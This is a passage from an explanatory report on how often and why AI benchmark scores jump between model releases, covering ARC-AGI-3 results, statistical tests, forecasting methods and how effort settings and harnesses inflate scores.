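Part of the rise from Opus 4.7's 0.18% to Opus 4.8's 1.5% may come from a change in the prompt. When ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8, it rewrote its standard prompt to invite models to carry notes forward from move to move. It didn't retest the six earlier models because it estimated that this would cost $40,000, according to Hacker News' *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*. The jump from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 came after the change, so it isn't affected.

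Mixing harnesses would distort the count more. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with settings that ARC Prize didn't use at the time. Comparing that score with GPT-5.5's 0.43% on the official test would add a fourth jump, even though this pair doesn't qualify as one on the standard harness.

### How many jumps a test has room for

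A score that starts at zero and never falls can gain 20 points at most five times, because after that it has reached 100%. It can gain 10 points at most ten times and 50 points at most twice, and it can cross 10% only once.

The fourfold test also limits how many jumps can be counted. On a set of 300 puzzles, a model has to solve at least six before chance cannot easily explain its lead over a model that solved none. Two more fourfold rises bring the score to 24 and then 96. Another would require solving 384 puzzles, more than the set contains.

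These limits depend on how many models a developer releases before the test stops being useful. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts the useful life of a typical benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, at one to three years. If a benchmark lasts two years and a developer releases a model every two months, there are 12 steps. Scores can then rise by 20 points on at most 42% of steps, rise by 50 points on at most 17%, and cross 10% on at most 8%. More frequent releases lower these limits even if the models improve just as much per year.

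Any particular set of pairs has a tighter limit. If a share q of the pairs gain at least x points and no score falls, the average gain must be at least q × x, so q can't be larger than the average gain divided by x. The pencil-puzzle pairs gained 4.2 points on average, so at most 42% of them could have gained ten. The actual share was 13%, because the two pairs that reached ten points gained far more than that.

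The 10% test is awkward for forecasting because once a line of models has crossed the threshold, it can't do so again unless a model first drops back below 10%. Sonnet with thinking, Opus with thinking and Gemini Pro have all now crossed it on these puzzles, so a rate of 20% from past pairs doesn't help predict the next release in those three lines on the same test.

ARC-AGI-2 results show how a high starting score limits the size of a jump. Between June and November 2026, ARC Prize recorded three steps in Anthropic's Fable and Opus lines, all starting from about 90%, and the largest gain was 3.8 points. Over the same months it recorded seven steps in four lines of lower-scoring models: Gemini Flash, Grok, DeepSeek Flash and Thinking Machines' Inkling Small. Four of the seven gained at least ten points, including one that took Inkling Small from 40.1% to 81.7%. Anthropic's models were still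 improving, since Opus 5 had just made its big jump on ARC-AGI-3, but their scores on ARC-AGI-2 were already too high to reflect the improvement.

Those four gains may depend on effort settings, which the results table doesn't list. ARC Prize's *Grok 4.6* (2026) reports that the model scored 67.1% on ARC-AGI-2 at its highest effort setting and 27.6% at its lowest. Grok 4.5 scored 52.6%, so Grok 4.6 is 14.5 points better at its highest setting and 25 points worse at its lowest.

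### Tests built to defeat current models

Few people publish a test that today's models already pass. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every leading model that ARC Prize tried scored below 1%, R&D World reported. ARC Prize made the test hard on purpose. It says its tests target the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level learning, and must advance as the models do. Developers do the same with their own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* describes a set of safety prompts the company built around cases its existing models weren't yet handling well.

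Models score near the bottom of a new, hard test at first, which makes a jump in the next year or two more likely. A forecaster who applies the base rate from these tests to an ordinary game will expect too many jumps.

The designers can also create a false jump by picking individual questions that a model got wrong. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of 100 puzzles. The designers run it once and keep the 80 or so puzzles it failed, so its score on that set is zero by construction. A successor that is no better will solve about 16 of the 80, or 20%, which passes all three tests for a jump. Running the old model again on the chosen puzzles before comparing it with anything avoids this problem.

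Selection also continues after a test comes out. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks, most of which had appeared in at least five reports from major developers. They called a benchmark saturated if ordinary noise could explain the gaps between its top five models. By this measure, 29 of the 60 were highly saturated, including about 43% of those less than two years old. Benchmarks on which no model makes progress are less likely to appear in that many reports, so a count based on a sample like this would probably miss many long periods when scores stayed flat and no jump happened.

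A benchmark's age is only a rough guide to how much scores can still rise. Akhtar and colleagues cited ARC-AGI as a benchmark that remained unsaturated despite years of exposure. By November 2026, the leading models all scored 98.5% on its first version.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran into the selection problem when it compared the upgrades from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It found dramatic gains both times, but it had looked for benchmarks that people cited widely in each period, especially ones the earlier model struggled with. It had little choice, because models already scored close to 100% before GPT-5 arrived on almost every benchmark where GPT-3 had done well enough to measure. The method suits Epoch AI's aim, which was to capture how much progress people perceived. But it can't be used to estimate how often an upgrade produces a big gain,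 because a benchmark with no big gain had little chance of being included.

These upgrades also span whole generations. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, o3 and several other models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. On the pencil puzzles, the score rose from 0% with GPT-4o to 6% with GPT-5, and no step from one model to the next passed any of the three tests.

Epoch AI also cites a measure that doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take people. On this measure, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 by a factor of 36, and GPT-5 on GPT-4 by a factor of 25. Both gains fit the longer exponential trend, so a new model can score far above its predecessor on the benchmarks of its day while improving at roughly the expected rate.

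### Results that people choose to report

A complete list of pairs protects a count from another kind of selection, in which people choose which results to post. Suppose someone tries all 15 pencil-puzzle pairs and publishes both ten-point jumps but only one in ten of the 13 other results. On average, readers will see two jumps and 1.3 non-jumps and conclude that 61% of releases jump, when the real share was 13%.

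The one-in-ten figure is made up, but the direction of the error isn't in doubt. The error is largest for the small private tests that people run on release day, because nobody records the ones that showed no jump.

Waugh's data largely avoids this, since the table includes the models that solved nothing. But the paper's release may have depended on its results, since a table full of zeros in mid-2025 would have been less interesting than one that showed the models starting to improve rapidly.

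### Discontinuities in other technologies

AI Impacts' study of sudden advances covers 38 trends in areas from bridge spans to book production. Twenty of them, or 53%, had at least one substantial discontinuity, meaning a jump worth ten or more years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts picked the trends because they seemed likely to contain a discontinuity, and it describes the result as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are in similar trends.

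The figure is also easy to misuse because it is a share of whole trends, some covering centuries, whereas a model release is equivalent to a single new data point. AI Impacts judged that 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a jump of at least 100 years that clearly broke from the earlier trend, but only 1.4% of new data points produced one. Quoting 32% as the chance that the next release will be a large jump would overstate it by a factor of more than 20.

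Neither figure also carries over directly to games. A jump equal to a century of progress is a far more demanding standard than a ten-point gain, and language models haven't existed for long enough to set a comparable trend. The closest match in the study is computer chess, where AI Impacts looked at the rating of the best program each year from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to even ten years of progress. But chess is a single game, and its ratings are continuous with no maximum, so they lack the floor and ceiling that make a solve rate rise so steeply in the middle.

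One advance can also appear in several trends at once. The 88 substantial discontinuities that AI Impacts found came from 63 events. Similarly, if a new model jumps ahead on six of the ten games it is tested on, those jumps may be six separate cases or one.

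## Estimating the next jump from earlier releases

A base rate gives the same estimate for every game, but a tester who has run the last few models on a game can also use their scores. If those models scored 0%, 1% and 5%, the next one seems more likely to jump than if all three had scored zero. Researchers have tried several ways to forecast results from earlier scores, mostly on large benchmarks rather than small games.

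### Recent gains on the same task

The simplest approach is to assume that if scores on a task have just risen quickly, the next model will bring another large gain. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a May 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, tested this on DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla and Google's PaLM, using tasks from BIG-Bench and from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects. For each task, it compared the gain from a small model to a medium one with the gain from the medium model to a large one.

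For the PaLM models, a task's gain from 8 to 62 billion parameters was almost unrelated to its gain from 62 to 540 billion. R² was 0.04, so the first gain accounted for only 4% of the variation in the second. A fast rise within the Gopher family didn't predict a fast rise from Gopher to Chinchilla either. The author had expected easy tasks to improve quickly at every step and hard ones slowly, and compared the result to company profits, where fast past growth supposedly doesn't predict fast future growth.

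Commenters objected that many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, so a few lucky guesses can move a score by several points. All the tasks in each comparison shared the same few models, so one commenter argued that the real sample size was one, not 62. Commenters also objected to the use of percentages, because a rise from 1% to 2% may reflect as much improvement as a much larger rise in the middle of the scale.

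The usual fix for the last problem is to convert each score p to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). On this scale, going from 1% to 2% is a step of 0.7, about the same as going from 50% to 67%. The author redid the Gopher comparison in log odds and still found no correlation.

The author replied that noise alone would have made the correlation between the two gains negative. The middle model's score counts towards both gains, so if luck makes it too high, the first gain looks too big and the second too small. If the scores were only independent noise of equal size, the correlation would be −0.5. The author did find a negative correlation among the smallest Gopher models, which were probably close to guessing, but a correlation of zero among the larger ones.

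But a commenter pointed out that this reply undermines the post's conclusion. If noise lowers the correlation and it is still zero, something else must be raising it, most likely that some tasks really do keep improving faster than others. The author thought it unlikely that the two effects would cancel out so closely every time.

The commenter's logic is sound, but it doesn't help forecasters much, because noise in the scores hides any real momentum from them. More questions per task or more models would reduce the noise.

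A gain in percentage points can be a misleading guide to the next gain even when there is hardly any noise. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 7 points over its predecessor. The next release, GPT-6 Astra, gained 55, and GPT-6.2 Astra then gained about 8.

### Fitting a curve to many models

A forecaster with more than three models can fit a curve. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) did this for BIG-Bench and MMLU with 36 models of 11 designs. The largest used roughly 100,000 times as much computing power as the smallest.

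The method first uses a known formula to estimate each model's pretraining loss from its size and the amount of text it learned from. It then uses an S-shaped curve to relate the loss to the benchmark score. To test the method, Epoch AI hid the results of the strongest models, fitted the curve to the rest, and compared its predictions with the hidden scores.

The average score over a whole benchmark was fairly predictable, with an average error of 6 percentage points for models with ten times the computing power of those used in the fit. Single tasks were harder to predict. The error was below 10% for more than half of them but far larger for some, especially multiple-choice tasks. The curves still predicted single tasks better than chance and better than averaging each task's past scores. Epoch AI thinks earlier analyses missed this because they looked at too few models, which fits the objections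 to the LessWrong post.

A simple reasoning game is more like a single task than a whole benchmark, so it is one of the harder cases to forecast. The method also needs some earlier progress. When all the known scores are low, the curve could turn upwards almost anywhere, and those are the cases where people want to forecast a jump.

Computing power is hard to use as a guide because outsiders seldom know how much a model used, and because the amount needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this amount falls about sixfold a year, though the estimates for different model families range from no change to a fiftyfold fall. A curve fitted to last year's models will therefore tend to underestimate this year's.

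### Capability and difficulty

Ho and colleagues also offer a way to forecast without knowing the computing power. They give each model a single number for its latent capability, an underlying ability inferred from its scores on many tests, and put the difficulty of each test on the same scale:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the test's steepness, or how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%.

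Suppose a game has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.5, and each new model is six units more capable than the last.

| Capability (C) | α(C − D) | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 136 | −7 | 0.1% | – |
| 142 | −4 | 2% | 2 |
| 148 | −1 | 27% | 25 |
| 154 | 2 | 88% | 61 |
| 160 | 5 | 99% | 11 |

Each model in the table improves on its predecessor by the same amount, but the gains in points are very unequal. The gain from 2% to 27% passes all three working tests for a jump, while the gain before it passes none on a benchmark of ordinary length. As in the 30-step puzzle example, steady improvement produces a sudden rise in the score.

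Under this formula, equal steps in capability produce equal steps in the log odds of the score, which are in the second column of the table. The ARC-AGI-3 scores look far more regular on that scale. The score rose from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and then to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, and each rise was a step of 3.0 in log odds. A forecaster who assumed in July that the next release would repeat Sol's step would have predicted Astra's score almost exactly.

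That agreement is partly luck, because the ARC-AGI-3 score isn't a plain solve rate and GPT-5.5 ran at a lower effort setting than Sol. The same method would then have failed for GPT-6.2 Astra. A third step of 3.0 would have taken Astra to 97%, but it scored 70.3%, a step of only 0.3.

A score of exactly zero is much less useful than a low one. On a test of 100 puzzles, models at 136, 130 and 100 would almost certainly all score zero. If each successor is six units better, the model at 136 is two releases away from scoring 27%, the model at 130 is three away, and the model at 100 is eight away. A longer test helps a little. If a model solves none of 300 puzzles, its true solve rate is probably below 1%, which in this example means a capability below about 141. The next release could then score anything from almost zero to about 17%.

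Ho and colleagues used a computer program to search for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because most models share several benchmarks with others, the method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average.

The main objection, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge, is that a single number can't capture a model's ability. Some Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Similarly, a model line could easily be unusually good or bad at one game.

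New tests pose a second problem. When nearly every known score is close to zero, D and α are hard to estimate, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. A forecaster who used those estimates without correcting them would predict too late a date for the jump.

### Looking for an ability before it appears

Another approach is to look for an ability in models that still fail the ordinary test. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave weak models extra training on a task (finetuning). Finetuned models began to succeed after less pretraining than models without finetuning, and finetuning on more examples reduced the amount needed further.

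To forecast the next jump, the researchers finetuned a set of weak models on different amounts of data. For each amount, they found the pretraining loss at which models began to succeed. They fitted a curve to these points and extended it to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. This gave an estimate of how low a model's pretraining loss must be before it succeeds without finetuning.

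They tried this on four benchmarks, using versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved during its training. They checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and all four forecasts were close to the true point. To see how early the method would have worked, they removed the strongest saved versions and tried again. They could forecast success about four times ahead in computing power on MMLU and a set of school maths problems, but only about two times ahead on the common sense and grammar benchmarks.

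Snell and colleagues' method predicts only up to a fourfold increase in training compute, which they contrast with the thousandfold increase OpenAI had reported for abilities its models already showed. They also tested only models that differed in size and amount of training text, not a switch to reasoning training, which accounts for many of the biggest jumps on games. Outsiders would struggle to use the method on leading models because developers don't publish versions saved during training.

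A developer could watch a single training run instead. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained small language models on the simple task of continuing a sequence from earlier in the text. Before a model can do this, it normally develops a component that looks back at the previous word. Howe measured when this component formed in 30 models that differed only in their random starting numbers, and used that timing to forecast when the ability would appear.

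In the typical run, the warning sign appeared 975 training steps before the ability, or about 15% of the training. Howe used 15 of the models to calibrate a 300-step forecast window, and the other 15 all gained the ability within it. Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on two new set-ups, where it was right for all 10 models in one and 9 of 10 in the other. The training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

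Howe also designed an artificial language to make the rule fail. Looking back at the previous word was useful for other reasons in this language, so the component formed in all 10 models that Howe had prevented from learning the ability, and the rule gave 10 false alarms. Adding a second signal, based on the model's behaviour, removed these false alarms. The method still only works if researchers know which component forms before the ability. They know this for copying a sequence, but would have to discover it for Connect Four.

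Luck in training also limits forecasts of this kind. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined ten training runs at each of several sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated count from 1 to 9. Some of the smallest models never learned it, while all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, though at different points in training. As with the addition models that Zhao and colleagues trained, a forecaster could estimate the probability that the next run would learn the task, but not predict when it would.

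### The size of new records

Benchmark scores can also be treated like sporting records. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, first modeled records in speedrunning, in which people compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. Speedrunning has many records, and the gains shrink in a regular way as records accumulate. The same kind of model worked on machine-learning benchmarks, for which they had 1,552 record improvements up to November 2021.

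For these benchmarks, the model is:

ln(gain in log odds) = a + b × ln(t) + random error

Here, t is the number of records so far, and a varies by benchmark. They estimated b at about −0.57, so a benchmark's eighth gain is typically about 30% as large as its first. When they held back the last record on each of 254 benchmarks, the model's average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no change.

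The random error matters more for jumps than the trend does. Its standard deviation is about 1 in the logarithm of the gain, so about 95% of gains should fall between one-seventh of the typical gain and seven times it. Erdil and Sevilla estimate that a gain ten times the recent size should happen about once in 50 records.

That figure covers only new records and leaves out every release that failed to set one, so it is not the chance that the next release will jump. Most of the data also predates the current kind of language model, and successive records may come from different developers. A much smaller surprise can also be enough for a jump. Going from 2% to 12% takes a step of only 1.9 in log odds, less than three times the step from 1% to 2%.

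### Tests for faster progress

All these methods assume that the next step will resemble earlier ones, so their forecasts will be too low if progress speeds up, as it did in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Someone who extended the trend in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models came out, would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

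Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the rate of progress had changed on four measures. The first was Epoch AI's capability index, a version of the scale that Ho and colleagues developed. The second was METR's estimate of the length of tasks that models can complete, and the third was an index of maths results. The fourth was based on WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to write working machine-learning code without outside tools.

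Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It used each curve to predict the following months, then added the next data point and repeated the process. This favours curves that predict new data well over those that only fit past data.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. On those three, two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line fit best.

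Small games could follow either pattern. A program can check their results, as in maths and coding, so developers can easily train on them. But WeirdML results are also easy to check, and Epoch AI suggests that progress there may not have sped up, because recent training has not focused on its tight limits. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a change.

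Speed-ups are also hard to recognise as they happen. Ho and colleagues built a detector and tested it on simulated data. It detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months under moderate noise. But when they simulated steady progress, it reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average. An alarm from this kind of detector justifies widening a forecast and looking for other evidence, but not doubling the expected gain.

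Faster progress per year doesn't necessarily mean bigger jumps between releases. If a developer improves its models twice as fast and also releases them twice as often, the average jump stays the same size.

### How forecasters have done

People can also combine this evidence with their own judgment, and some of their past forecasts can now be checked. In 2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, predicted benchmark scores for June 2022. They expected 57% on MMLU, and the best model scored 68%. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, they expected about 13%, and the best model scored 50%. They had thought even 20% extremely unlikely, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra.

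Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters did. A year later, he made new forecasts for July 2023 that were much more accurate, and both results fell near the middle of the predicted range.

A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts with what had happened by mid-2025. The superforecasters had given the eventual result on MATH a 9.3% chance, and the experts had given it 21.4%. For the result on MMLU, the figures were 7.2% and 25%. For AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, they were 2.3% and 8.6%.

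Across all 38 questions that could be scored, including some on subjects such as climate and weapons, individual forecasters did no better than the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. A careful extrapolation is therefore a sensible starting point for a game, and a forecaster should have a specific reason to depart from it.

Forecasts for 2025 were much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey of 421 people, many of whom worked in AI and expected rapid progress. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, is scored on a scale where 1 is the level of a human expert, rather than as a percentage.

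| Benchmark | Best score when the survey ran | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was nearly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The best score on FrontierMath was 2% until OpenAI announced o3, so the biggest surprise on that benchmark came from a single announcement. Forecasters who knew about the o3 result predicted the following year well.

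Other forecasters overestimated progress. Cotra's forecasts in the same survey were somewhat too high on the benchmarks. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress. Its later *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that actual progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace.

In 2026, forecasters again tended to underestimate progress. Cotra made new forecasts on January 14 and within weeks concluded that those for software work were much too cautious (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence). In October, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and AI experts less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's own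 March 2025 projection of the existing trend had also been too slow.

Forecasters have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it. But nearly all their forecasts concerned broad benchmarks or professional work, and games may differ. According to Planned Obsolescence, the experts AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 overestimated progress at playing games and underestimated progress with language.

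### A forecast for a game at 2%

Suppose the last two releases in a model line, tested with the same settings, solved 1% and 2% of 300 puzzles from a game. A tester wants to know what the next release will score and how likely it is to reach at least 12%, a gain of ten percentage points or more.

The newer model scored at least ten points higher than its predecessor in two of the 15 pencil-puzzle pairs and three of the 12 ARC-AGI-3 pairs. This gives a starting base rate of 5 in 27, or 19%.

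On its own, the game's trend points to another small gain. The solve rate rose from 1% to 2%, a step of 0.7 in log odds, and another step of that size would give 4%. The trend is a weak guide, though, because 1% and 2% of 300 puzzles are only three and six solutions. Such small counts can't rule out true solve rates of 0.5% and 3%, and the same calculation with those rates would give 16%.

The spread of step sizes in Erdil and Sevilla's data gives a rough idea of how much the next step might differ from the last. To reach 12%, the model needs a step 2.7 times as large as the previous one. If the typical step is 0.7 and the logarithm of step size has a standard deviation of 1, the chance is about 16%. If the typical step also shrinks with each record, as it did in their data, the chance falls to about 8%.

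The last adjustment uses other models' gains over their predecessors, measured in log odds so that different starting scores matter less. For example, the pencil-puzzle score rose from 4.3% for Gemini 3 Pro to 20% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a step of 1.7 in log odds. The same step would raise a score of 2% to 10%. We can calculate this step for the 12 pencil-puzzle pairs whose older model solved at least one puzzle, and for ten of the ARC-AGI-3 pairs if we treat the scores as solve rates.

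| Method | Central forecast | Chance of gaining ten points |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate alone | – | 19% |
| Repeat the last step, with the record model's spread | 4% | 16% |
| Steps from the pencil puzzles | 6% | 8% (1 of 12) |
| Steps from ARC-AGI-3 | 14% | 60% (6 of 10) |

The two sets of real steps differ widely. The pencil-puzzle results end in early 2026 and include several minor releases, while the ARC-AGI-3 results come from a period of very fast progress on a test that leading developers were watching closely. An ordinary game probably falls in between. A game that nobody trains on is more like the pencil puzzles, and a release that the developer presents as a new generation is more like the big steps on ARC-AGI-3.

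Without any such information, a reasonable forecast is a score of about 7%, with an 80% range from 2% to 30%. The chance of a ten-point gain is about 25%, close to the average of the four methods. A different reference class could support any chance from about 10% to 60%, so a forecast of 25% should include that range.

The other two working tests are easier to pass from this starting point. Of the 22 real steps, nine (41%) would take the model from 2% to at least 10%, and 13 (59%) would take it to at least 8%, a fourfold rise. Only Google's step from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon, which covered more than half a year, would take it past 50%.

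## How a score can jump when the model has changed little

The forecast for the game at 2% assumes that the next score will be a fair measurement. But a score can rise sharply because of luck, a higher reasoning effort, a different harness, or training aimed at the test. A tester can check for all four, though training aimed at the test is the hardest to rule out.

### Sampling error

Suppose a model solves 3 of 30 puzzles and its successor solves 9. The gain is 20 percentage points, twice what the ten-point test requires. But if the two models were equally good, the 12 solutions would fall at random among the 60 attempts, and one of the models would get at least nine of them about 10% of the time. That probability, calculated with Fisher's exact test, is above the usual 5% limit. The successor would have had to solve 11 puzzles to get below it. With 100 puzzles per model and the same solve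 rates, chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in 1,000.

If both models attempted the same 30 puzzles, it also matters which ones they solved. If the successor solved the predecessor's three and six more, only six results changed, all in the successor's favour. Six coin tosses all land the same way up only about 3% of the time. If the models solved entirely different puzzles, the successor gained nine and lost three, and chance produces a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. The totals are 3 and 9 in both cases, so testers should publish the result for every puzzle.

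Small groups of puzzles make false jumps common. Waugh warns that with only 15 pencil puzzles of each type, solving one more puzzle raises a model's score on that type by 6.7 percentage points. At the rate of false jumps estimated earlier, a model that was no better than its predecessor would appear to jump on about three of the 20 types, so someone who looked through all 20 for a jump would almost always find one.

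People who try a new model on release day often play a single game. If both models win half their games, there is a 25% chance that the old one loses and the new one wins. Lunt's players also met only once at each game, so any one of those results is very weak evidence of skill, although each player's total over 30 matches is stronger evidence.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a statistical guide to testing language models, noted that most question-and-answer tests still lacked error bars. The usual formula for the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the solve rate and n is the number of puzzles. This formula fails on small tests. If a model solves none of 20 puzzles, the formula gives an error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model would certainly never solve one. The Wilson interval gives a much more sensible range of 0% to 16% for the same result.

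The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. One of its examples is a 20-question test in which a model spells out strings of letters using 26 tools that each type one letter.

Ranking two models reliably takes many questions unless their scores are far apart. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) estimated how large the gap between two models has to be on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for a small random sample of its questions to rank them reliably. The gap had to be about 6 points with 50 questions and about 4 points with 100.

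ARC-AGI-3 has only 55 semi-private games, and ARC Prize uses a single run instead of averaging several. If the results are close to all-or-nothing, GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% means it solved about 34 games, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% means it solved about 39. Luck could easily explain a difference of four or five games, but not the rise from GPT-5.6 Sol, whose 7.8% amounts to about four games.

The easiest check is to run the old model again on the same puzzles, which shows how much its score varies by chance from one run to the next. The tester needs new puzzles to find out whether the original ones happened to suit the new model.

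### Reasoning effort

On the pencil puzzles, changing GPT-5.2's effort setting raised the score far more than the two upgrades from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 did. The upgrades raised the single-answer score at medium effort by 3.3 points. Moving GPT-5.2 from no reasoning to its highest setting raised it by almost 27. When the model could check the board as it went, it solved none of 30 puzzles without reasoning and 11 at high effort.

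A tester who changes the effort setting along with the model can therefore get widely different results. GPT-5.1 solved 23 of the 300 puzzles at medium effort. The table compares that score with GPT-5.2's scores at four effort settings.

| GPT-5.2's effort | Solved (of 300) | Change from GPT-5.1 at medium | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −7.3 points | none |
| Medium | 28 | +1.7 points | none |
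| High | 62 | +13.0 points | ten-point gain, crosses 10% |
| Highest | 81 | +19.3 points | ten-point gain, crosses 10% |

Only the medium row compares the two models at the same setting. Someone who hadn't noticed that the settings differed could post any of the other rows in good faith.

Developers' own tables need the same care. OpenAI's launch results for GPT-6 Astra give each model's best score at any effort level. OpenAI later changed one of GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity scores from 5.5% to 11.5%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the higher score came from an effort level that customers can't buy.

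High effort also brings timeouts. At GPT-5.2's highest setting, 35% of Waugh's requests failed without returning an answer, all after one to four hours, so Waugh suspects a time limit on OpenAI's servers. The model solved 81 of the roughly 195 puzzles it answered, or 42%. A successor that reasoned no better but finished sooner could raise the score from 27% to 42%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the puzzles that took longest were probably harder than average.

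A setting called "medium" can mean more reasoning in one model than in another, so it is safer to run both models at every setting and record how much text each one produces. If the successor at a low setting beats the predecessor at its highest, effort is unlikely to explain the higher score. GPT-6 Astra comes close to meeting that standard, because at medium effort it beat Sol's score at maximum effort.

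### What the harness lets a model remember

When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, OpenAI studied its games and blamed the score on two features of the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness deleted the model's hidden reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind the moves, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

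The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, Sol's input could include only about the last 42 boards.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it already used in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

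OpenAI argues that its models learn in training to build on their earlier reasoning, and that its products preserve this reasoning. On this view, the official score measured Sol under conditions that its ordinary users don't face.

On the public games, where OpenAI ran its test, the two settings made Sol's score 2.9 times as high. The Decoder compared the 38.3% with the official 7.8%, a ratio of 4.9, which overstates the effect because the official score comes from the semi-private games.

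ARC Prize deliberately kept its harness simple and gave every model the same prompt. It argued that a generally intelligent system wouldn't need software built for the task. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares taking the official test to walking into a testing centre with no practice, advice or tools.

An early experiment supports ARC Prize's concern. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the whole public set. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but it scored 0% on another game, BP35, with or without the harness. Someone who tested only the TR87 variant would have seen a large jump even though the model hadn't changed.

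OpenAI and ARC Prize were largely worried about different kinds of software. After OpenAI published its results, Chollet, who designed the original puzzles, distinguished between the two. He objected to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general-purpose API settings that are open to all users and not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when developers use different settings, but thought this acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

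OpenAI's two settings count as permitted because the company already used them in its products. Other cases are harder to classify. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness for AI agents, reported 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.2%. It says developers use the same harness for ordinary work. But even a general harness reflects people's choices, and *ARC-AGI-3* counts the choice of tools among the ways to raise a score without improving the model.

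### Matching the scores for Sol and Astra

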